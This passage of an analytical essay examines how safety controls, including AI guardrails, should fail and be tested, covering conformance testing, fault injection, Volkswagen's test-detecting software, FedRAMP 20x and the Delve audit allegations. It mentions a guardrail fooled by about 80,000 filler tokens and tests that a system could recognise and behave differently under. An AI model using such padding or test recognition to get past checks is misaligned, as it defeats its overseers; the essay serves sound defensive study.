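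The approver's name matters because someone whose bonus depends on keeping the chatbot running should not be the only person who decides what happens when its filter breaks. Where the harm would fall on customers, they could sometimes make the choice themselves. Cloudflare said in December 2025 that some of its services would probably offer customers this choice. It would not work for biological weapons, because most of the people at risk are not customers.

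No single rule suits every control, although one would be simpler and would remove the temptation to argue for exceptions. Always failing open would have let anyone into the internal applications that Access protects, and always failing closed would keep stopping whole websites because of a faulty bot score. Even the same control can need to fail open in some situations and closed in others. A revocation check that fails open helps someone who has just received a suspicious program by email, but it is nearly useless to someone on an attacker's Wi-Fi.

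## Can conformance tests show that a control behaves as declared?

A conformance test needs a specification, an input, a list of allowed outputs and a rule for deciding pass or fail. In the chatbot filter's nightly test, the specification is the registry entry, the input is a harmless request with the classifier delayed, and the only allowed output is a refusal. The gateway fails the test if it does anything else.

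A conformance test must fail a control that does nothing when its declared behavior requires a response. A gateway that waits forever for a broken classifier produces no output, so a test that looks only for wrong outputs will miss the failure.

### Silence as a result

Computer scientists have a precise definition of conformance, *ioco* (input-output conformance), which Brandán Briones, Gerhold and colleagues (2025), in *Time for Quiescence*, set out in full. Applied to the filter, the gateway conforms to its entry if

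out(gateway after σ) ⊆ out(entry after σ), for every σ that the entry describes

Here σ is a sequence of events, such as "a request arrives and the classifier does not reply within two seconds", and out(…) is the set of outputs that can follow it. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second, so the gateway may do only what the entry allows.

After that timeout, the entry allows only a refusal.

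| What the gateway does | If silence is not an output | If silence is an output |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | {refuse}, conforms | {refuse}, conforms |
| Passes the request | {pass}, fails | {pass}, fails |
| Hangs | { }, conforms | {silence}, fails |

The hanging gateway conforms in the middle column because its set of outputs is empty, and the empty set is a subset of every set. *Compositionality, Decompositionality and Refinement in Input/Output Conformance Testing* (2016) explains that testing theorists made silence, or *quiescence*, an observable result so that tests could reject programs that never produce any output. Silence can also be the correct result. While the filter is working, its owner should get no alerts, so a test should fail if one arrives.

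Testers cannot wait forever to confirm that a control produces no output, so they set a time limit. Brandán Briones and colleagues prove that adding a limit to an ioco model leaves every verdict unchanged, as long as all real outputs arrive before it. Retries can easily break that condition. *Explaining Process, Instrument and Data-Path Causes in Plain Language* (2026) tests a tool that uses a language model to explain incidents to operators and falls back on a fixed template. The tool waited at most 3 seconds for each response but tried three times, so when the model's server stopped responding, the template took up to 10.3 seconds to appear. A tester who stopped waiting after five seconds would have recorded no output. The filter's entry should therefore specify the number of attempts as well as the two-second limit.

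The definition also assumes that a program accepts every input at all times. A crashed gateway doesn't, so the tester has to record "connection refused" as an output. ioco checks only the sequences that the specification describes. If the entry omits crashes, the gateway can do anything after a crash and still conform.

### Breaking one control on purpose

*Fault injection* means deliberately causing a failure to see what a system does. Engineers could try it on a test copy of the chatbot. They would first send a harmless request with everything working, and it should pass. Without this first test, a gateway that refused everything would look correct in most of the later ones.

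They also need a request that the filter must refuse. A nonsense phrase will do if they set the classifier to score it 0.9. The expected results below come from the filter's entry and, for the log, from the corrected table of filter and logger states.

| Fault | How to cause it | Harmless request | Marked phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow classifier | Delay its reply by 3 seconds | Refuse | Refuse |
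| Crashed classifier | Stop the program | Refuse | Refuse |
| Unreadable new settings | Replace the file with random text | Pass | Refuse |
| No valid settings | Also delete the saved copy and restart | Refuse | Refuse |
| No log, filter working | Block the connection to the log | Pass | Refuse |
| No log, filter off | Do the same with the filter off | Refuse | Refuse |

For each row, the engineers also check whether the owner got the alert that the entry requires. While the log is down, they have to read the gateway's replies directly. They then remove the fault and send both requests again, because a filter can fail correctly but then not recover.

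In the third row, the harmless request passes whether the filter is running on its old settings or has stopped working altogether, so the marked phrase is needed to tell the two apart.

A conformance test can be broken and still pass. The fifth row has the same expected results as a normal day, so if an engineer mistypes the command that blocks the log, the test passes even though the log was never blocked. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 67 checks on a personal-assistant system that had been running empty strings for months. Wu now breaks the system on purpose to confirm that each check raises an alarm. For the chatbot, engineers could set the test gateway to let requests through on a timeout and make sure the nightly test fails.

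Stopping a program is the easiest fault to inject, but it doesn't test faults that leave the program running. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), a study of the cloud software OpenStack, notes that preventing a service from starting tests different behavior than a small defect that lets it run and spread inconsistent data. For example, a faulty classifier might give every request a score of 0.1, promptly and in the right format. None of the entry's failed states describes this fault, but the marked phrase would expose it.

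### Little evidence from AI guardrails

Several recent papers declare how an AI *guardrail*, or safety filter, should fail. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that guards against leaks of confidential data through coding agents. It blocks the prompt if its classifier takes more than 10 seconds, sends an unreadable reply, returns an unknown decision or can't be reached. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway whose designers had to decide what happens to a request when each component breaks. Their access and data-protection rules fail closed, and their monitoring fails open. They also keep the names and formats that two of their programs share in one machine-readable file, and the build fails if either program's code departs from it. This is a conformance test, but it checks the shared names and formats rather than failure behavior.

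Researchers have published few results from breaking the guardrails themselves. They have mostly injected faults into the tools that AI agents use. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) describes itself as the first systematic use of *chaos engineering*, the practice of deliberately causing failures in running systems, to evaluate agents. Of the six earlier benchmarks it compares, five had no fault injection and one had some. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) injects seven kinds of fault into tools, including timeouts, malformed output and outdated information. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (2026) gives agents empty or incomplete tool results that look successful, then checks whether the agents refuse and wrongly cite a safety rule.

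The closest result comes from the tool that explains incidents. Its developers caused four kinds of server failure in two software frameworks, with five incidents for each combination, and the template appeared in all 40 trials. But a missing explanation is much less dangerous than a missing filter. Madatha's 45 injected violations, described earlier, tested whether working controls caught bad input, not what broken controls do.

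*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question how to adapt fault injection and related methods to agents, whose failures often come from faulty reasoning rather than faulty hardware or code. Adapting these methods to guardrails is easier, because a classifier that doesn't reply is an ordinary software fault that engineers have known how to cause for decades. Vendors may well run such tests without publishing them.

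The results would matter because some AI supervisors quite often fail to give a verdict. *BELLS-O* (2026) evaluates models and filters that supervise other models, and counts "no verdict" as a separate outcome. On its content moderation prompts, 32 of 47 configurations returned a label every time. The worst, which used gpt-oss-20b, gave no verdict on 19.7 percent of prompts. If a company used that configuration as the chatbot's classifier, the entry's line for an invalid reply would determine what happened to about a fifth of similar requests.

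### Before release and on the live system

Engineers can break any part of the test copy before release because nobody depends on it, but the live system may differ from the copy.

Wu's assistant had 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and 827 other checks. Over eight weeks, it had 22 incidents that went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In one, a component looked for a registry file in three places, but the release process had put it somewhere else. The component switched to an unfiltered mode for five days, and nobody read the log line recording the switch. The unit tests all passed because their folders were arranged according to the same wrong assumption about the file's location. Another fault occurred because a protective wrapper relied on a program called `timeout`, which was on the Linux machines used for development but not on the Mac that ran the assistant.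 The wrapper therefore reported every tool as unavailable.

People noticed about 70 percent of the silent failures by looking at the assistant's output. This is weaker evidence against automated tests than it seems, because Wu counted only incidents in which every automated indicator had looked healthy for a time, which excludes failures that a test caught immediately. The sample also covers a single system, whose owner classified the incidents with help from an AI model. Wu's audit of 15 incidents is more useful. The 827 checks and their predecessors had prevented none of these incidents, but after the repairs the checks could stop 87 percent from happening again.

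Harmless test requests, sent regularly through the live system, can catch differences that don't appear in the test copy. For example, a program could send the marked phrase through every serving surface every ten minutes. If Anthropic had done this on its contractor platforms, it would probably have discovered within minutes, rather than after eleven months, that its biological-weapons filters were off. But somebody would have had to include those platforms in the list of surfaces.

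Causing failures on a live system is riskier. One option is to delay the classifier only for test requests, which the gateway identifies by a secret code. An outsider who learns the code can use it to bypass the filter if the filter fails open, but can only get requests refused if it fails closed. A safer option is to take one live server out of service, break its connection to the classifier and send it only test requests. This tests the real software and settings, but not with real traffic.

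### What a clean record proves

Suppose the gateway wrongly lets a request through with probability *p* each time the classifier times out. The chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate.

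| Tests without a failure | Upper bound | Possible failures in 100 million timeouts |
|---|---|---|
| 365 (one a night for a year) | 0.8% | About 820,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 100 |

The true number may be zero, but 1,000 tests without a failure can't rule out 300,000 unfiltered requests. A single failure among the 1,000 would raise the upper bound on the failure rate to about 0.5 percent.

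The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A nightly test at 3 a.m. runs on an idle gateway, but timeouts are more likely when traffic is heavy. A thousand short test requests may also miss failures that occur on long ones. In an exploratory test in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a guardrail labeled a harmful request safe after the testers padded it with roughly 80,000 filler tokens (fragments of text). An attacker who finds such a request can send it repeatedly, so the failure rate in random tests would be a poor guide to the harm.

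Repeating the same test may add very little. If the gateway always treats identical requests identically, 1,000 repeats provide no more evidence than one test. Similarly, the 40 clean trials of the explanation tool would give a bound of about 7 percent if they were random draws, but they were repeats of only eight combinations of fault and framework. Repetition is more informative for AI classifiers because they are less predictable. In *BELLS-O*, the number of prompts on which gpt-oss-20b gave no verdict varied from 260 to 299 between identical runs, even with the model's randomness setting at zero.

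### Testing combinations of faults

Most teams could not test all 15,625 joint states of the six five-state controls in the earlier example, but most software failures need only a few conditions at once. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* reports that, in studies from 1999 to 2004, one or two factors caused most failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three or more. Kuhn (2012), in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, describes a device that failed when two conditions were met: its altitude adjustment was set to 0 meters and its flow was below 2.2 liters per minute. The Engineer's *NIST updates debugging software* reports that two interacting variables trigger 70 to 95 percent of failures, and that practically none need more than six.

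Testers can use a *covering array*, a set of tests that includes every combination of states for any two controls, or any three, and so on.

| Every combination of states for | Tests needed for six controls |
|---|---|
| Any 2 controls | 25 |
| Any 3 controls | 125 |
| Any 4 controls | 625 |
| All 6 controls | 15,625 |

The 25 tests are easy to construct. Number each control's states from 0 to 4, and choose two numbers, *a* and *b*, from the same range. Then set the six controls to

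b, a, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b, a + 4b

and replace any number above 4 with its remainder after division by 5. For example, a = 2 and b = 3 gives the states 3, 2, 0, 3, 1 and 4. There are 25 ways to choose *a* and *b*. The states of any two controls are enough to work out both numbers, so each pair of states appears in exactly one test.

Testing every pair of factors can still miss important faults. Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 required a combination of three: the older routing software, the emergency killswitch, and a type of rule that the killswitch had never been used on. Testing every three-way combination would have found the fault if someone had listed all three as factors. NIST warns that even larger test arrays do not guarantee finding every defect, although several studies found that covering combinations of four to six factors caught everything that exhaustive testing did.

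The pattern in NIST's data may not hold for failed safety controls, because the data come from ordinary software, such as medical devices and web browsers. Failed controls may interact in other ways. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026), a survey of methods for validating AI agents, leaves open whether defenses against prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI reads) interfere with mechanisms that keep a damaged system running.

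### The car that recognized its test

All of these methods assume that a product behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. Volkswagen sold hundreds of thousands of diesel cars in the United States that behaved differently during tests.

US regulators measured emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place, while the car followed a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the schedule. In a statement of facts attached to its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice, the company admitted that its cars met the limit for nitrogen oxides during tests but sometimes emitted 35 times the limit on the road.

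In 2012, parts of some Volkswagen cars began to break. The company's engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained their exhaust systems. So they made the cars start in road mode and switch to test mode only when they recognized a test. To recognize tests more reliably, the cars also checked whether the steering wheel was being turned, since nobody turns it on a dynamometer. Volkswagen later installed these changes in cars it had already sold, through an update that its employees presented to customers and regulators as an improvement.

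*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports emissions from three diesel cars, measured on ordinary roads with portable instruments. Two of them, Cars A and B, were Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.043 grams per kilometer.

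| Car | Laboratory | Highway | Los Angeles streets | Hills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 | 0.614 | 0.989 | 1.505 |
| B | 0.016 | 0.344 | 0.809 | 0.671 |
| C | Not tested | 0.048 | 0.070 | 0.409 |

The researchers could rule out several innocent explanations. When they tested car B with both their portable instruments and a laboratory's, the nitrogen oxide results agreed to within about 10 percent over the phases of the standard test. None of the cars showed a fault code. The road tests started with warm engines, which normally emit less than cold ones. Car C had exhaust-cleaning technology similar to car B's, but its emissions stayed close to the limit except in the hills, so road driving alone could not explain the difference.

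The researchers still didn't know the cause, but suggested possibilities such as an undersized catalyst in car B. A conformance test can reveal a mismatch without showing its cause. The explanation took another 17 months. California's regulators ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions, while Volkswagen's employees blamed driving patterns and technical problems. After the regulators threatened not to approve the 2016 models, one employee told them in August 2015, against instructions, that the cars treated emissions differently on the dynamometer. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests*.

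Outside testing was not enough by itself. Regulators also had independent laboratories, but they used a driving schedule that Volkswagen knew in advance. The university's drives exposed the difference because the software could not detect that they were tests.

The chatbot filter's nightly test would be just as easy to recognize, since it always uses the same three-second delay and perhaps the same account and wording. An engineer tired of false alarms might, without intending to cheat, send the test account's traffic to a quiet server. The test would then pass every night, whether or not the filter worked for users. It would help if someone outside the team that owns the filter chose the time, account, wording and serving surface, and changed them often.

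An auditor can also use real failures. The gateway's log should list every request for which the classifier took longer than two seconds, and the auditor can count how many of them ended in a refusal. These requests come from ordinary users, so the gateway can't detect a test and behave differently. But a gateway that has stopped logging would omit the requests the auditor needs, so the auditor should also compare the total number of logged requests with an independent count, such as the one used for billing.

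## What does the record of compliance automation show?

An auditor can compare a gateway's log with its billing records in seconds if both are data files. In most security audits, though, the auditor reads written descriptions, interviews staff and looks at screenshots, often only once a year. The US government has tried to replace this paperwork with software for the cloud services it buys, and so have many startups that sell "compliance automation" to companies whose customers want proof of good security.

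### One control, from catalog to result

NIST maintains a catalog of more than a thousand security controls, on subjects from fire protection to encryption. The Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) is NIST's machine-readable format for the catalog and the documents that build on it.

The control closest to a registry's failure lines is SC-24, "Fail in Known State". Its text has three blanks, which STIGViewer's *Fail in Known State* shows with their OSCAL codes. An organization must fill in which failures of which components it has in mind, what state the system goes to when they happen, and what information it preserves. Here is SC-24's path through five OSCAL documents, much simplified and with invented values for the chatbot filter:

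```yaml
catalog:                # written by NIST
  sc-24: fail to {state} for {failures}, preserving {information}
profile:                # written by NIST or a program such as FedRAMP
  high baseline: includes sc-24
system security plan:   # written by whoever runs the chatbot
  failures: classifier gives no reply in 2 seconds
  state: gateway refuses every request
  information: log of requests
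assessment plan:        # written by the assessor
  activity: delay the classifier by 3 seconds, send 20 requests
  method: test
assessment results:     # written by the assessor
  activity: performed on 14 May, 20 refusals
  finding: satisfied
```

The profile determines who must adopt SC-24. NIST sorts federal systems into Low, Moderate and High by how much harm a security failure could do. UpGuard's *SC-24*, a vendor's reference page, lists the control under High only, and Cloudaware's *SC-24 Fail in Known State (H)* reproduces it from the High baseline for cloud services. A federal system must therefore adopt SC-24 only if a failure could do severe or catastrophic harm. Other organizations may adopt it, but most are not obliged to declare a failure state for anything.

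The assessment plan and the assessment results share a structure. According to NIST's *Complete v1.0.1 XML Metaschema Reference*, an "activity" in the plan is something the assessor intends to do, and an activity in the results is something the assessor did. A program can compare the two files and list every planned test that nobody ran, which is hard to do with two long prose reports.

SC-24 requires only a known state, although UpGuard summarizes it as requiring a "predetermined secure state". A filter that lets every request through during an outage would satisfy the control if the security plan declared this behavior. SC-24 also has only one blank for the state, however many failures the organization lists. The filter in the invented entry refuses requests when its classifier crashes but keeps running on old settings when it can't read new ones. A sentence in the blank could describe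 both behaviors, but a program could not then check them separately.

A program can tell whether the blank is empty, but it would have trouble recognizing that an answer such as "an appropriate secure configuration" doesn't commit anyone to a particular state. ATO Pathways' *sc-24_odp.02* gives the official guideline for this blank, under which the assessor checks the paperwork to see whether the known state "is defined". The assessor must separately establish that the system goes to that state, and may do so by test, by interview or by reading documents. Two files can therefore both end in "satisfied" even if one assessor made the classifier fail to test the system and the other read a policy about the classifier.

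Because SC-24 is a separate control, like the similar row in the Secure Controls Framework, OSCAL doesn't require the entries for other controls, such as access checks, malware filters and logs, to state what happens when those controls fail. OSCAL does have a status field for each control, but its values, such as "planned" and "partial", describe how far the organization has got with installing the control, not whether the control has timed out.

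An organization could add the missing lines itself, because OSCAL allows extra properties with locally chosen names. It would also need a rule that rejects any security plan without them. For a company that already uses OSCAL, this seems the cheapest way to build a strict registry, though other organizations' tools would probably ignore the extra properties.

### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP is the program that approves cloud services for use by US agencies. Under its older route, called Rev5 after the fifth revision of NIST's catalog, a provider describes in writing how it meets each control. In 2025 the program began testing a replacement, FedRAMP 20x, built around *Key Security Indicators*. Each indicator is a security capability that a cloud service should have. The provider demonstrates the capability, as far as possible, with software that checks the live service and reports the result as data.

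Under the older route, a provider might write two pages on how its staff log in with a second factor, such as a hardware key, as well as a password. Under 20x, a program could query the login system every day and report that 212 of 214 accounts have a second factor. That report is much harder to make up, and it goes out of date in a day rather than a year, but someone still has to decide whether 212 out of 214 is a pass.

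The first pilot covered the Low level. FedRAMP opened it to any provider of cloud-native software, waived the usual agency sponsor requirement, and offered successful services a 12-month authorization. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that 26 complete packages arrived between 30 May and 18 August 2025. The first authorizations followed in late July, but staff finished reviewing only 13 submissions. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, told MeriTalk that the program had too few staff for so many submissions and that too many of them "were not good enough". Automating the evidence had moved the bottleneck to the reviewers, much as in the queue for cryptographic modules.

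The second pilot, at the Moderate level, was deliberately smaller. Only certain providers could apply, such as those with a complete package from the first round and those selling AI services the program had prioritized. MeriTalk reported a target of 10 authorizations between mid-October and mid-December. FedRAMP (2025) told its board that a government shutdown had left a gap in the schedule, and the pilot ran from 18 November 2025 to the end of March 2026.

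FedRAMP (2026) received 14 qualifying submissions. It authorized the first group, which it had limited to three participants, on 6 March. By 27 April it had authorized six more providers, with others to follow. This is close to the target, though more than four months late.

It is hard to tell how much time the automation saved. The first authorizations came 108 days after the pilot opened, while the older written route took under 30 days per package, according to Waterman's December letter. The 30 days cover only FedRAMP's own processing, and providers may spend many months writing before that starts, so the comparison is biased against the pilot. Still, the written route had become faster without indicators, so quick reviews alone are weak evidence for 20x.

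FedRAMP lists seven practices that significantly sped up its reviews. Three concern the checks. Providers used machine-readable files with a consistent structure, they clearly defined what would count as a failed check, and the assessor read the code that ran the checks. The other four help people find and understand the material: quick access to the submission, a pleasant interface, a short explanation of what each piece of evidence is for, and the assessor's comments placed next to the provider's results. Most of this would also speed up a review of paper documents.

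Assessors valued the collaboration but, according to FedRAMP, "faced a lack of clarity regarding the necessary depth and coverage of testing". The difficulty arises because each provider designs its own way to demonstrate security. FedRAMP praises this feature in the same document, and it spares providers from ticking boxes that don't suit their service, but it also lets two services pass the same indicator on very different evidence. For the login indicator, one provider might check that a setting is on. Another might try to log in without the second factor, from every kind of account, and confirm that the attempt fails. Without a rule about depth, the assessor has to judge personally whether to accept the first check or demand the second, and the provider is likely to argue for the one that takes less work.

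About nine authorizations are enough to show that providers can deliver evidence in this form and that the government will accept it for services holding moderately sensitive data, but not that the authorized services are safer. FedRAMP's recap doesn't compare the weaknesses found through 20x with those found through the older route, and it was early for such a comparison. The pilots also stopped below the High level, so the older baselines wouldn't have required any of these services to adopt SC-24.

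### Why nobody agrees on how much software can check

FedRAMP's account of the second pilot does not include the share of checks that ran without a person. That share would depend heavily on what counts as a check. An example is a set of five controls that a software company might have, observed over a month in which nothing breaks, nobody attacks and no customer leaves.

| Control | Is there a document? | Is the setting right? | Did software see it work? |
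|---|---|---|---|
| Staff log in with a second factor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The filter refuses requests if its classifier fails | Yes | Yes | No |
| Systems delete a customer's data when the customer leaves | Yes | Yes | No |
| Staff follow a plan after a breach | Yes | No setting exists | No |
| The board reviews security risks | Yes | No setting exists | No |
| Share that software can check | 100% | 60% | 20% |

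All three percentages are correct answers to "what share of these controls can software check?" The first, which vendors will naturally prefer, is the least informative, because a program that confirms that board minutes exist does not establish whether the board met.

The 20 percent in the last column isn't fixed either. The second and third controls act only when something triggers them, so software that only monitors can't check them in a month when nothing does. Engineers can test them by delaying the classifier on purpose, and by creating a fake customer, closing the account and looking for leftover data. That would raise the share to 60 percent without any change to the controls. The last two controls would still need people, because a breach plan is largely a list of things for people to do.

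The share of controls that software can check also depends on the type of company. A cloud-native service keeps most of its settings where a program can read them, and FedRAMP's first pilot accepted only such services. The same software would check a smaller share at a hospital with a server room, paper visitor logs and medical devices from several decades.

Vendors often report counts instead of the share of controls they automate, and counts are a worse measure of coverage. A company with 50 servers and 100 controls could run 50 automated tests, one per server, that all check the same encryption control and so cover only 1 percent of its controls. Delve, a startup whose automation became the subject of a public dispute in 2026, has answered its critics by citing 120 integrations and 600 automated tests, but neither figure can be converted into a share of controls.

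### The accusations against Delve

Companies that sell software to other businesses usually need a *SOC 2* report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on their security controls. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over some months. The accountants' own trade press had been uneasy about the market for these reports for some time. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* counts dozens of tool vendors, some of which promise "compliance" within weeks or even hours, though that is not a term used in SOC 2 examinations. KPMG, a large audit firm with an obvious interest in the matter, adds that pressure to get a report has also brought new entrants into the audit business.

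Delve was one of these vendors. Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar dropped out of MIT in 2023 to build it and joined the startup accelerator Y Combinator, and the company reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Sherry's *The Delve Scandal* recounts that on 18 March 2026 an anonymous account published a long article accusing the company of faking its customers' compliance.

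In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026) claims to work for a current or former customer of Delve, the company, and to have compared notes with others. The main allegations are that Delve gave customers ready-made records of board meetings, risk assessments and security exercises that never took place, and that it wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions itself and audit firms then signed them. DeepDelver also alleges that most of Delve's "integrations" were forms for uploading screenshots, and that customers could publish a web page listing their security measures before they had done any work. DeepDelver's own company allegedly used such a page to close deals.

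The article's best evidence is a set of 575 files linked from a spreadsheet that was open to the public in late 2025. DeepDelver set aside 81 forms for a different standard and searched the text of the other 494 files, all SOC 2 reports, of which 259 were Type II.

| Text in the reports | How many contain it |
|---|---|
| A sentence about scanning devices for security problems | 493 of 494 |
| A sentence with the grammatical error "an … Policies" | 492 of 494 |
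| A conclusion that no security incident had occurred, with the same word missing | 259 of 259 |
| A conclusion that no customer had left | 259 of 259 |

The first two rows are weaker evidence than they seem. They come from the part of the report in which the company describes itself, and many small software companies use the same cloud providers and tools. Shared wording there, including shared mistakes, shows that the reports came from a template, which nobody disputes.

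The last two rows are different, because they are statements of fact about what happened at each company. Suppose, generously, that each company had a 95 percent chance of losing no customers during its audit period. If the companies were independent of each other, the chance that all 259 lost none would be

0.95²⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0000017

or about 1 in 600,000. At 99 percent it would be about 7 percent, but few businesses keep their customers that reliably. It is much more likely that the sentence was in the template too, and that nobody had asked the 259 companies about their customers before it appeared in their reports.

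Other details support the same conclusion. Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had supplied a description of its systems. Somebody had typed nonsense such as "sdf" into a few rows of the spreadsheet, and the same letters appeared in drafts that looked finished. In all 259 Type II reports, the test result for a control on cybersecurity insurance was that no incidents had occurred, which does not show whether the company was insured.

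All of this concerns drafts, however, and Delve's defense depends on the difference between a draft and a final report. In *Response to Misleading Claims*, published two days after the article, Delve denied producing fake evidence or issuing audit reports. It said its automation platform gives auditors access to evidence and customers a draft to edit, and that licensed auditors then "independently test controls" and issue the final reports. Delve argued that similar language is to be expected because customers adopt a standard set of controls and the auditors supply the templates. It described the ready-made minutes and policies as starting points that customers had to revise.

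It is unclear whether the auditors did any work between the draft and the signature. DeepDelver compared one company's draft with its published report, found no difference except the signature, and claims that the other companies in the spreadsheet show the same pattern. If so, this is hard to reconcile with independent testing, since 259 inquiries by auditors should have found at least one departed customer. But readers have only DeepDelver's word for how many final reports it compared. The auditors' working papers would show what work they did, but those papers are not public. One of the audit firms, Accorp, has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the consultancy Development Corporate.

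In Delve's second statement, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik apologized to customers and wrote that the company had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. Delve was removing some audit firms from its network, offering free repeat audits, and stopping any automation that touched auditors' work. Kaushik also blamed a "coordinated, targeted cyberattack" by someone who had bought Delve's product under false pretenses and copied internal data. Kaushik called the articles a mix of fabricated claims and data taken out of context.

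Delve does not admit in the apology that evidence was fabricated. But the statement describes the document at the center of the article as Delve's own audit tracking spreadsheet, so the company seems to accept that the spreadsheet is genuine. Whether a whistleblower or an attacker copied the spreadsheet affects who may have broken the law, but not whether 259 reports contain the same sentence.

The Tech reported that Y Combinator had quietly dropped Delve by 9 April, but that business decision doesn't establish the facts. A Business Insider article from April, apparently republished on the site ShowBiz & Sports Lifestyle, describes lawsuits over a data breach at Mercor, a company that hires gig workers to train AI. One suit also names Delve and the maker of the LiteLLM gateway, because Delve had allegedly certified that maker's security. Another names only Mercor, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki,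 which traces the breach to a compromise of LiteLLM. These complaints are only allegations, and a court could find that the breach had nothing to do with anyone's audit. None of these documents contains a finding against Delve by a court or regulator.

IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that some of the affected companies handle the health information of millions of Americans. If their compliance reports prove worthless, the customers may be liable too, even those who believed the reports were valid. DeepDelver admits that their own company knowingly adopted inaccurate policies because correcting them would have taken a week.

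### How automated evidence goes wrong

A control registry is also a form of compliance automation, so it can fail in the same ways. It would prevent some of these failures but make others more likely.

A registry would help most with out-of-date evidence. A screenshot of a laptop's settings may be wrong a week after someone takes it. In a registry, each result can have a date and an expiry, so that a filter with no successful test in the past 48 hours counts as untested. FedRAMP found that showing results over time also made people more confident in a provider's security. The remaining risk is that an old result gets a new date, for example when a program can't reach the filter and resends the last answer it received.

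Errors of scope are the next easiest to find. An audit can be accurate about everything it covers and still mislead if it leaves out the dangerous part of the system. DeepDelver alleges that one customer's report claimed to cover five categories, including privacy and availability, but listed only security tests. A program could quickly find this error by matching each claimed category to a test. To find a serving surface that is missing from the registry, the program must compare the registry with a list kept for another purpose, such as the accounts the company bills or the addresses that receive traffic.

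Checks can also be faulty, reporting a pass when they should report a failure or nothing at all. The 67 checks in Wu's assistant that ran empty strings for months had this fault. A registry gives an assessor something to compare the test code with, but if a company generates all its tests from the registry, one wrong line produces the same wrong test on every serving surface, and comparing those tests with each other would not reveal the error. Somebody who did not write the registry entry therefore has to read it, as FedRAMP's assessors read providers' checking code.

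A check can also work perfectly and measure the wrong thing. Completed training courses are a common proxy for careful staff, and an installed malware scanner is a proxy for clean laptops. A registry that requires a test of each failure state is better than most proxies because it tests what the control does rather than whether the company owns one. But it still measures whether the control behaves as its entry specifies, not how much harm it prevents. If managers reward teams for the share of states with a declared and tested behavior, teams will have a reason to list fewer states, since they can reach 100 percent by deleting the difficult ones.

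A registry could do real damage by making evidence easier to invent. Writing 494 false reports by hand would take a lot of effort, and they would probably contradict each other somewhere. Filling in a template takes seconds, and a program can fill in thousands with plausible dates and results. Ready-made entries for common filters would tempt busy engineers in the same way as ready-made board minutes, even if nobody intended fraud. Standard formats also make copies easier to find, and DeepDelver needed only a text search. But with slightly more care, a forger could have made the copies harder to find by having the program vary the wording and invent a few departed customers.

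The remedy is to collect some evidence that the company can't prepare in advance. For example, an auditor can make up a nonsense phrase on the morning of a filter test, send it through the public app and then look for it in the company's log. If the phrase is there, nobody can have written that log line before that morning.

All of this assumes that the auditor wants to find problems. The company being audited normally chooses and pays the auditor, and it can switch to another the next year. DeepDelver reports that Delve's price for a SOC 2 package fell from $15,000 to $6,000 during negotiations, with another certification and a penetration test included. A director of one certification firm allegedly offered two audits for less than $2,000. At $100 an hour, that would pay for less than 20 hours of work on both audits, including writing the reports. An auditor on those terms has little time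 to break a classifier and watch what happens, and little reason to report a bad result.

A registry does nothing to fix this and might make it worse, because cheaper evidence lets auditors compete even more on price. NIST's reviewers partly address the problem for cryptographic modules, but no equivalent reviewer checks each SOC 2 report.

Reviewing every report would be slow, as the cryptography queue shows, but a reviewer could repeat the tests for a random sample. If one report in ten were fabricated, a sample of 30 would include at least one fabricated report with a probability of 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 percent. An industry that produces thousands of reports can afford 30 repeat audits. The reviewer would have to choose the sample, and someone other than the companies and their auditors would have to pay for the review.

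## Could a registry verify the safeguards on frontier AI models?

A registry could help an AI developer confirm that its safeguards are running everywhere they should be. Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on one group of platforms for eleven months, and the company published a safety report during that time without noticing the gap. But a registry cannot verify that a running filter recognizes dangerous requests.

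### The layers, and what developers publish about them

A *safeguard* is a control that an AI developer places on a model or on access to it. The first layer is training the model to refuse harmful requests. Developers may also filter prompts and answers, run programs that review logs later, and set rules about who may use the model without the filters.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's version of these layers. The filters are language models that read prompts and answers in real time and block a narrow range of harmful information, at first only about biological weapons. Anthropic described three kinds of use (prohibited, clearly permissible, and permissible but close to the threat), generated artificial conversations of each kind, and trained the filters to tell them apart. The programs that review logs are slower and more accurate, because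 no user is waiting for them, but they can't stop an answer that has already gone out. Vetted organizations whose legitimate work resembles the threat can get exemptions from some of the filters, but Anthropic still monitors these organizations.

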